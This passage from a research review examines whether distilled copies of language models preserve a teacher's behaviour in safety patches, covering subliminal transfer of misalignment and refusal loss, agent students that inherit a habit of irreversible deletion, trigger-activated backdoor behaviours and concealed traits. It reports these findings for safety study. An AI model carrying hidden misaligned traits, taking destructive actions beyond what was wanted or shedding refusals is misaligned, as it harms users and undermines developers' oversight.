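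Students' scores were a poor predictor of how closely they matched the teacher. On 12 of the 14 tasks with a fixed answer, agreement with the teacher had no statistically significant correlation with the student's performance. On the other two, both sets of arithmetic word problems, students that agreed less with the teacher tended to do better (rank correlations of −0.63 and −0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). For the written reasoning, none of the 11 correlations was distinguishable from zero.

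It may be unwise to read too much into the negative results. Larger students tended to score higher and to agree less with their teachers, so size alone could produce an inverse relation between score and agreement.

The missing correlations matter more for a safety patch because they mean a developer can't infer from a good benchmark score that the copy behaves like its teacher. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) both treat this as settled.

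In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), Zhan, Jing and colleagues investigated why distilling language models sometimes fails outright. They compared small Gemma and Qwen models with larger ones from the same families before any distillation. The average KL divergence per token was between 0.12 and 0.21 on mathematics and between 0.50 and 1.09 on open-ended requests. In a mathematical solution, the preceding text nearly determines most tokens, and the two models differ mainly at the few points where the reasoning could branch. An open-ended answer could continue in many ways at almost every word, so the student has much more to match.

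The researchers also trained some teachers to be hard to copy. One such Qwen teacher scored 65% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 63% for the ordinary version, but its student scored 22%, compared with 50% for the ordinary teacher's student. Some of the failed students reached a correct answer, began to recheck it and then switched to a wrong one. When the researchers had the teacher continue from the same point, it kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. Nobody would deliberately build a safety patch this way, but the experiment shows that a change to a teacher can leave its own test score intact and still make its student much worse.

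### How an average hides a rare failure

Training lowers an average loss, and a student can fail completely on a rare prompt without moving that average much. Suppose the teacher always refuses a certain request, and on that prompt the student is off by 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Under forward KL this means

$$-\log S(\text{refuse}) = 5, \qquad S(\text{refuse}) = e^{-5} \approx 0.007.$$

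The student now refuses less than 1% of the time, so the behaviour is gone. If such prompts make up one in 10,000 and the student matches its teacher on all the others, the average loss rises by

$$\frac{5}{10{,}000} = 0.0005.$$

For comparison, the best ImageNet students in Stanton's experiments had an average KL divergence of 0.142, which varied by about 0.001 between runs. A rise of 0.0005 would be too small to distinguish from that variation. If the developer averages over tokens and only the first word of a 200-token answer is mismatched, the rise is 200 times smaller still.

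The same dilution weakens the training signal that might correct the fault. A random sample of 5,000 training prompts has about a 61% chance of containing no prompt of this kind. But a chatbot that answers ten million requests a day would receive about a thousand such prompts daily.

Much of the average divergence between teacher and student comes from differences that hardly matter. Zhan and colleagues found that common tokens such as "a", "the" and the comma contributed a disproportionate share of the divergence, but only when they measured it over the whole vocabulary rather than just the most likely tokens. Their explanation is that models give these common tokens a little probability everywhere, even where they make no sense, and that teacher and student differ slightly in how much. A student can lower its loss by matching these tiny probabilities and still get a rare refusal wrong.

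The average divergence between a teacher and its student can reveal little about whether distillation will work. On the mathematics problems, the altered Qwen teacher diverged from the untrained student by 0.207 per token and the ordinary teacher by 0.208, yet only one of them produced a working student.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a projection. Developers train and test a student on only some of the teacher's behaviours, so it can match the teacher on those and differ on others, just as two different objects can cast the same shadow. In one example, researchers rewrote computer programs without changing what they did, then checked whether student models that analyse code still behaved like their teachers. They found discrepancies of up to 62% that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Wang says a good average score can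 also conceal changes in rare behaviour and in the boundary between answering and refusing, both of which a safety patch is supposed to leave alone.

### When departing from the teacher helps

The usual reply is that these departures are no cause for worry, because a student that departs from its teacher often does better. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) give the most developed version of this argument in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*. They plotted the teacher's confidence against the student's for each example, rather than averaging, in more than 20 combinations of model and dataset. On images, where the teacher was unsure of its answer, the student was usually even less sure. On most text tasks, where the teacher was confident, the student was more confident. This pattern appeared even when the teacher and student had the same design.

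They trace the pattern to the way gradient descent learns. In a simple linear model, training picks up strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. By time $t$, the model has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern of strength $\lambda$. The student learns from what the teacher has learned, so the two fractions multiply. If the teacher has learned 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, a student trained for just as long learns about 98% and 25%. Weak patterns are often noise, so a student that learns less of them may make better predictions than its teacher.

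This is a gain when the purpose is compression, because the developer wants a small model that gives right answers and uses the teacher only to get one. Teachers make mistakes. By one measure that Zhan and colleagues used, a teacher favoured a wrong answer over a right one on 23% of problems in one mathematics test and on as many as 66% in a test of general knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows algebraically that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly its teacher's error.

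Fidelity and accuracy can rise together, even in compression. Lanzillotta and colleagues found this when students had less data than their teachers. With a tenth of the data, a distilled student was about 25 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than one trained on the correct labels. A weak student can gain a lot of accuracy by matching a competent teacher. Fidelity and accuracy conflict later, when most of what remains to be copied is the teacher's mistakes.

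In an edit, by contrast, the teacher already has the behaviour the developer wants, or the nearest available version of it. Any departure the developer didn't want is a side effect, even if the student scores higher. In one of Stanton's experiments, a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative was right 79.4% of the time, its student was right 80.4% of the time, and the two agreed on 86.5% of reviews. With only two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the student must have corrected the teacher on about 7.2% of reviews and introduced new errors on about 6.3%. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would show the one-point improvement but not the changed verdicts on 13.5% of reviews.

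The exaggerated confidence would also be a side effect. If it carried over to chatbots, a teacher that refuses a borderline request 84% of the time might produce a student that almost always refuses it. Tuning distillation by benchmark score could make this drift from the teacher worse. When Lanzillotta and colleagues flattened the probabilities used in distillation, their students became more accurate on new images but agreed less with the teacher on the training images.

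Some differences from the teacher could be welcome. If the edit damaged the teacher's arithmetic, a student that recovered some of the original model's skill would be closer to what the developer wanted. But a loss that measures only distance from the teacher doesn't favour such repairs over new faults.

### From image classifiers to safety patches

Most of the evidence on causes comes from image classifiers. Stanton's team repeated the basic result on film reviews, and Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated it on a toy language model, so the gap is not limited to image models. But its size may not carry over to chatbots, which choose hundreds of tokens in a row rather than a single label. If two chatbots have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they have only about a 13% chance of producing the same 200-token answer, though many of the differences will be harmless changes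 of wording. The mechanism may also differ. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, distillation made the internal features of image models more like the teacher's, but often made those of language models less like the teacher's.

The most important difference is where the student starts. The ResNet students that failed to match their teachers started from random or nearly random weights. A typical safety patch starts from the original model, which is close to the teacher's weights if the edit was small. Stanton's mixing experiment suggests that such a student should match its teacher much more closely than 80% or 85%. In the linear model of Nagarajan and colleagues, too, a student that starts with the weak patterns in place keeps most of them, because training changes them slowly.

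A copy that starts from random weights can still end up close to its teacher. When Lee and colleagues trained small language models to copy a perfect teacher, the average KL divergence fell close to zero from either starting point. This is good evidence that distillation doesn't have to fail on common text, though the average could be close to zero even if the copy had lost the refusal in the example above.

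Starting close to the teacher also doesn't guarantee that a student will stay close. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3-32B student on the model's own responses. The student began as an exact copy of its teacher and still drifted, even though training only had to preserve the match, not find one.

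## The view that the copy inherits traits nobody meant to pass on

A copy can also drift by inheriting traits from its teacher that the developer never meant to pass on. A hereditary trait is one that reappears in students trained on the teacher's outputs. Often the outputs display the trait and the student copies it. The cause is less obvious in subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait from unrelated data. Experiments leave little doubt that this can happen in language models. They are weaker evidence about safety patches, because in most of them the teacher had gained a trait, while a patch is supposed to remove one.

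### Owls, numbers and misalignment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's first message) telling it to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and threw out every response that contained anything but numbers in a set format. Then they fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining responses. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model named owls much more often than the original did. They found the same effect with other animals and with trees.

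Training on lists of numbers might by itself change a model's preferences. To check, the researchers trained a control student on numbers that the original model had written without a system prompt. The owl student's preference for owls was also stronger than the control student's.

Misalignment passed to students in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Traits also passed through code. The researchers read many examples and had language models classify them, but neither method reliably found hidden references in the data.

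The effect depended on which model the student started from. Numbers written by a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, states the condition as having the same "or behaviourally matched" base models, which could include a student that has different weights but behaves similarly.

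Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested every pairing of three models. They used a system prompt to make each teacher malicious and had it write 40,000 number sequences. Each student trained on the 10,000 that its own probabilities linked most strongly to the malicious prompt, which should have favoured transfer. The table gives the share of the students' later answers that were misaligned:

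| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

No student reached 1% when its teacher was a different model. The Llama student of a Llama teacher didn't either, so a shared base model does not guarantee transfer. A shared base model is not always necessary either, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

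### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why shared weights matter. Let teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L_T$, for instance one that is low when the model favours owls, so its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. If $\Delta\theta_S$ is the resulting change in its weights, the theorem states that

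$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, it therefore never raises the teacher's loss:

$$L_T(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_S) \approx L_T(\theta_0) - \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta\theta_T\cdot\Delta\theta_S \le L_T(\theta_0).$$

A short derivation in Zhang and Chen (2026), *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, shows where the inequality comes from. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, and a gradient step that closes this gap is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta\theta_T$. Its product with the teacher's step is

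$$\Delta\theta_T^\top J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T = \lVert J\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2,$$

which is a square and can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates.

A toy network has two weights, and raising the second makes it favour owls. The teacher's training raises only that weight, by 1, while the student keeps the original weights. When the network continues a list of numbers, its output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.5 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.5 higher than the student's. The output doesn't show which weight changed, so a gradient step raises both in proportion to their influence, by 0.5 and 0.25 times the learning rate. The student moves towards owls even though it has seen only numbers. In a student with other starting weights, raising the second weight might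 lower the output. Training that student to raise its output would then lower the second weight and move it away from owls.

The theorem assumes that the two models share a design and starting weights, and that each takes a single small training step. Real distillation takes thousands of steps, and the teacher's weights may have moved far from their starting values. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect, so it would still hold if the transfer were too small to notice.

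Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this kind of inheritance over many training steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student, which started from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student read an average of 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

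At 78% of the steps, the student's update also had a component that improved digit reading. This component was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the gradient for matching the three outputs and the gradient for reading digits (1 would mean they were parallel). But when the researchers removed it at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. A student can therefore match its training data equally well whether or not it has inherited the trait.

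Other work on digit networks qualifies the role of shared starting weights and small steps. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that closely matched starting weights are not necessary if the output layers are compatible. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, transfer grew and then declined as the teacher moved further from the common start. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that the number of meaningless outputs limits how much the student can learn through them. A language model gives a probability to every token in a large vocabulary, so by this reasoning its student should have far more to learn from.

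### How numbers can carry a preference

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the owl experiment. A teacher with a system prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, and only its instructions differ. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. The researchers computed one for each trait by comparing the model's activations $h$ with and without the trait prompt, averaged over many requests $x$:

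$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

On this account, a prompt about loving cats in effect adds a vector to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats when the subject is animals, and slightly changes which digits it chooses when the subject is numbers. The change in digits has no meaning and depends on the teacher's particular weights. A student with the same weights learns to reproduce the digits by adding a similar vector to its own activations, which also gives it the preference for cats.

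Blank and colleagues tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, transfer almost stopped. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the numbers still passed on the preference. In the trained student, resetting the activations along the learned vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait. A single vector therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect.

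This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that did not change the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences transferred. Students learned to imitate even random vectors, but showed no recognisable trait. A developer who looks only for recognisable traits could miss such changes.

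Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced the signal in the training text to a small number of divergence tokens, which are positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. For example, if a list has reached "285, 574, 38", a teacher that loves owls might continue with a 4 and one that loves cats with a 7, although the two agree on nearly every other digit. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team left the divergence tokens out of the training loss. An earlier theory held that some numbers are entangled with some words, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi's team still found transfer after excluding the entangled tokens.

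These findings are compatible. Divergence tokens are where the signal sits in the text, and the steering vector is what the student learns from them. Liu and colleagues add an account of how weak signals build up. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they define the preference gap as

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}, p) - \text{average of } \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}, p).$$

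Over the teacher's own responses, the expected gap equals an average KL divergence, so it is never negative and is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the responses at all. A single example's gap only weakly predicts the effect of training on that example, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 between the gap and the change after one training step. When the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85.

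*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides further evidence that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer rose by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

### An effect that comes and goes

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model. In their experiments, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 1% of answers with an add-on of rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

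The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training did so 13% of the time with an empty one. Nief's team removed most of the effect by switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the training prompt.

The conditions that produce the effect are common in safety patches, although these results make it look fragile. Developers often use LoRA to change a model with little compute, and a company that trains with a system prompt will probably use the same prompt in its product. Even an empty prompt does not always prevent transfer. In some runs, the formatting markers around every chat message were enough to trigger the trait.

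The evidence also does not yet show that full fine-tuning is safe. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The digit networks learned subliminally without LoRA. The negative results come mostly from tests of animal preferences in models with a few billion weights.

### How transfer grows with the change to the teacher

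A preference for wolves is harmless, so König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied the loss of refusals. They weakened two teachers, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, by subtracting a steering vector for refusal at several strengths. Each teacher answered 1,000 harmless requests, and a student that started from the original model's weights trained on the answers with LoRA. The researchers then put 100 harmful requests to teachers and students. These are the shares of unsafe responses:

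| Steering strength | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues summarise each pair with a transfer ratio, which divides the student's change by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{teacher's rate} - \text{unsteered teacher's rate}}.$$

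For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. Qwen students lost more of their refusals with every increase in steering. Llama students lost refusals only once their teacher answered almost every harmful request, and the ratio was still just 0.25 to 0.32. The paper suggests that Llama's original safety training reduced the signal's effect, but does not test this.

König and colleagues trained only one student per setting, and they did not steer a teacher in a random direction to see whether any disturbance would weaken refusals. The training data were also ordinary prose. A teacher that has lost its caution may write more compliantly even when the request is harmless, and a student could learn that style from the text itself, so the ratios probably mix subliminal learning with ordinary imitation. The result still matters to developers, because a screen for harmful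 requests would have let every prompt through.

### Agents that learn to delete

The same uncertainty affects the best evidence on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis fine-tuned a Llama model, the teacher, on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files. The researchers dropped every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "remove" and "wipe", and trained a student on the rest.

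The student was tested on tasks such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive or flag. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate depended heavily on chance, with three training runs giving 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A language model audited the filtered plans but removed only one in 1,200, and students trained on the rest were no safer.

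Some of the increase was unrelated to the teacher's preference for deletion. Dang's team trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one, and its student still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. These teachers' plans were short and went straight to an action, which may have taught students to act before investigating. The researchers then let agents investigate before acting and ran their commands in a simulated environment. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

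It isn't clear how the habit passed from teacher to student. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the selection of surviving tasks may have conveyed some information about the bias. Simple copying is unlikely, because the surviving plans used milder actions than the control teacher's. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became more destructive on average, which shared weights can't explain.

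Only the student's default choice in ambiguous cases had changed, and ordinary tests would have missed it. The student scored 65.7% on the MMLU exam, against 68.4% for the original, and did slightly better than the original on arithmetic word problems. It also nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

### What follows for an edited copy

A typical safety patch meets the shared-weights condition because teacher and student both start from the original model. The theorem's $\Delta\theta_T$ is then the edit itself, including any side effects, and imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student in that direction.

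Some of this inheritance may help the developer, since a student could pick up more caution than its examples show. Dang's team took students of the teacher that preferred reversible actions and tested them on tasks that required deletion. The students took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. However, the filter had left reversible actions in the plans they were trained on, so the students may just have imitated those.

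Unwanted effects of the edit can spread in the same way. Suppose training a teacher to refuse questions about culturing viruses also made it curt with people who ask about flu. A developer who noticed this might distil only on arithmetic and programming to keep the curtness out of the student, but the student could become curt about flu anyway.

If the teacher merely hides a trait that the original model had, a student that starts from the original's weights already has that trait, as with Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The teacher doesn't need to transmit it.

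Subliminal learning is a separate danger when the teacher has a trait that the student's starting weights lack. This could happen in Greenblatt's plan because the possibly misaligned teacher and its student share a base model.

Little research has tested whether a teacher model can pass on a trait that it conceals. The teacher models in the work of Cloud, Blank and König showed their traits whenever a prompt called for them, and only the training data showed no sign of those traits. Dang's team came closer to testing concealment, with a teacher that was meant to act destructively only when it saw a trigger phrase. Its students did not measurably inherit this habit, with changes between −1.0 and +0.2 percentage points. But the teacher had learned the habit only weakly, which may be why it didn't transfer.

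Whether a copy inherits a trait probably depends on how the teacher hides it. In Blank's experiment, numbers written with the cat vector removed carried almost no preference, so a copy may not inherit a trait that is inactive while the teacher writes. If the teacher instead keeps the trait active internally and suppresses only its visible expression, its probabilities could still pass the trait on, as Lee and colleagues suspect happened with the tree stories.

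Shared starting weights may also matter less when the trait and the training data belong to separate tasks. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, then retrained a copy of each to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the unaltered network and were trained to match the altered one on digits only. In a very narrow network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as its teacher. Wider networks passed on less, and networks designed for images passed on almost nothing. These were tiny classifiers, and language models may keep their tasks less separate, since misalignment did pass between language models through lists of numbers.

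## The view that careful training keeps drift small

A developer controls much of what determines how far a copy drifts, including who writes the training text, how large the training steps are and which tokens count towards the loss. Researchers who hold the fourth view therefore attribute drift to careless training and think better training can keep it small. Experiments support this more strongly for mathematics, programming and general knowledge than for refusals. Good training also does not protect a student model from a bad teacher model.

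### Text that the student writes itself

Teaching a model a new skill often damages its other abilities (catastrophic forgetting). In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured this in four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. They trained each model to follow precise instructions (tested with IFEval), answer MMLU questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger Llama model with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones. They then tested every model on the skills it had not practised, on mathematics and on refusing harmful requests.

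Supervised fine-tuning on MMLU raised the largest Llama model's score by 11.1 points but lowered its other results by an average of 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the other results. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 10.4 points but lowered its other results by 29.2, while reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 29.2 points, again without lowering the other results.

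This is odd at first sight, because supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, while reinforcement learning minimises a form of reverse KL, which is more tolerant of lost behaviour. Chen and colleagues explain the result with a toy model whose distribution has an old part and a new part:

$$\pi(y) = \alpha\, q_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, q_{\text{new}}(y).$$

Examples of the new task fall where $q_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the loss on each one is about

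$$-\log(1-\alpha) - \log q_{\text{new}}(y).$$

Training can lower the forward KL by improving the new part of the model, $q_{\text{new}}$, or by shrinking $\alpha$, the weight on the old part, which amounts to forgetting. Reverse KL uses examples the model draws itself, and many of these come from the old part, which already matches the target and so doesn't need to change. In a simulation, learning the new part under forward KL reduced the overlap with the old part by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reverse KL left the old part almost intact. But when the simulated model had only a single part, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL, so the explanation depends on a language model's skills being fairly separate.

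The researchers also tested whether some other feature of reinforcement learning protected the old skills. In most cases forgetting stayed low without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. It also stayed low under an older, simpler algorithm. This left the source of the training text as the likely reason for the low forgetting. The text did not have to be new at every step, since supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote fresh answers before each pass through the data. Forgetting was still severe when the model wrote its answers only once, before training began, which is how the data for many safety patches is made.

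These results concern average accuracy on broad skills, so they do not show that on-policy training preserves a refusal that the model rarely needs.

### Smaller training steps

The training settings Chen's team used may explain much of the damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the experiment in which the Llama model had lost 38.5 points. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning gained as much on MMLU as reinforcement learning and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. Chen's team had tried a lower learning rate, but their models then learned the new task less well. Joshi's team also varied the batch size. Smaller batches mean more steps per pass through the data, so the model can learn as much while taking smaller steps.

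They then compared supervised fine-tuning with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning. In this method, a copy of the model sees the correct answer and uses it to score the student's own attempt token by token. For each method, they picked the settings with the best sum of points gained on the new task and points kept elsewhere. The table gives the results for a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, with losses averaged over nine other categories of ability:

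| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | On-policy: gain | On-policy: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as the on-policy method on chemistry and tool use, but worse on the bar exam. With a loss of at most three points allowed elsewhere, it gained 7.3 points on the bar exam, compared with 18.5 for the on-policy method. The on-policy method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Who writes the training text therefore still matters, though less than Chen's figures suggest.

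A developer who tunes a patch only for the target change could easily choose damaging settings. On chemistry, choosing settings by the new task's score alone raised supervised fine-tuning's score on that task by another 2.2 points but lowered its performance elsewhere by another 7.1. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished damaging runs from harmless ones. Most of the damage appeared in tests that require a model to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, were comparatively stable.

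Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage, with similar performance on the new task. They also compared several remedies, including LoRA, model averaging and their own method, which weights tokens differently in the loss. Their method did best, but none removed the trade-off completely.

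Small weight changes can also protect safety behaviour. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, found that small models became less safe when they were trained on a larger model's reasoning examples. Scaling down the weight changes preserved safety early in training. Computing the loss only on tokens that the small models could not already predict with confidence kept them safe for longer.

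Step size can't be the whole answer, because Thinking Machines Lab's Qwen model drifted at every practical learning rate even though it was training on its own responses. A short calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose teacher and student both open with "Sorry" 84% of the time and "Sure" 16%. If the sampled response opens with token $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for token $a$ is

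$$S(a) - \mathbf{1}[a = y],$$

where the last term is 1 if $a$ is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. For the token "Sorry", this is −0.16 when the response opens with "Sorry" and +0.84 when it opens with "Sure". The two cancel on average, since $0.84 \times (-0.16) + 0.16 \times 0.84 = 0$, but they rarely cancel exactly in a finite batch. Each batch therefore moves a student that already matches its teacher. If the developer trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities instead, the gradient of forward KL is

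$$S(a) - T(a),$$

which is zero on every example as long as the two models agree. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can therefore avoid this source of drift, and one who has only its text can reduce it with smaller steps or more samples.

### Training on another model's answers

Training a model on off-model data, meaning text written by a different model, can cause damage that common tests miss. A developer might need such data if the original model can't be trusted to write honest examples. In 2026, researchers used LoRA to train several students on other models' answers to general chat requests from the Alpaca dataset. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests.

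The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on two sets of mathematical problems, MATH-500 and a harder set from olympiads. These problems usually require a long chain of reasoning, whereas an MMLU answer is a single token. Within MATH-500, losses were larger on harder problems. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematical questions, but removing them made no difference. The losses varied widely between teacher-student pairs.

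The researchers considered four explanations. Imitation of weaker teachers, one of the four, does not seem to explain all of the losses. Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models. A line fitted to the results for all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good.

How improbable the teacher's text was to the student only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers by the same teacher were even less probable to the student and did much less harm. These results are evidence against another possible explanation, that very improbable text had pushed the student's weights in erratic directions.

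Training might also have had the same effect as adding random noise to the weights, which should damage a model in every context. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of examples labelled "mode A", which contained the student's own answers, and examples labelled "mode B", which contained the teacher's. The trained student solved problems as well as before with "mode A" in its system prompt and worse with "mode B", a difference that random noise would not produce.

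The researchers favour the explanation that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for instance, normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, but stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model. The best evidence for this explanation is that a little further training on chat answers the student had written before the damage usually restored its original scores, although those answers were unrelated to the tests. They can hardly have retaught the model olympiad mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived.

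Several other results support the same conclusion, though the researchers consider each one weak evidence on its own. When they began a damaged Qwen model's solution with a few lines written by the undamaged model, its performance improved much faster than a Llama model's did with the same help. Student models that can reason in writing before answering lost less performance when the researchers trained them only on final answers and turned written reasoning back on for the test.

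Some of the ability may really have been lost. In one test, the researchers let the original Qwen model and its damaged copy try each olympiad problem up to 64 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The gap narrowed with more attempts but did not close, and some narrowing is expected anyway because both models get closer to the maximum score. Fine-tuning all the weights also gave less reassuring results than LoRA. Qwen students still recovered fully after further training on their own answers, but a 70-billion-weight Llama student did not, and it did worse in both modes of the labelled test.

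Training on the student's own earlier answers did little harm in these experiments, even when a prompt had made the student write them like a pirate. But Chen's team saw severe forgetting when they trained a model on its own earlier answers. The difference may come from the data and the settings, since they kept only correct answers to a narrow task and used a high learning rate by default.

The teacher in a typical safety patch is an edited copy of the student's starting model, so the two probably reason in much the same style. The risk of drift is greater when a developer chooses an outside teacher for its more reliable refusals. Testing the student on MMLU and IFEval would then miss the abilities most at risk.

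Retraining a student on its own earlier answers also has a drawback, because those answers come from the model that needed the patch. In a follow-up that measured the trade-off, one team planted 15 hidden behaviours in a Qwen model, each with its own trigger. Another team tried to remove them without knowing the triggers, by training the model on answers from a small Llama model. The researchers scored each result by how often the planted behaviour failed to appear and by how much of the model's MATH-500 score remained.

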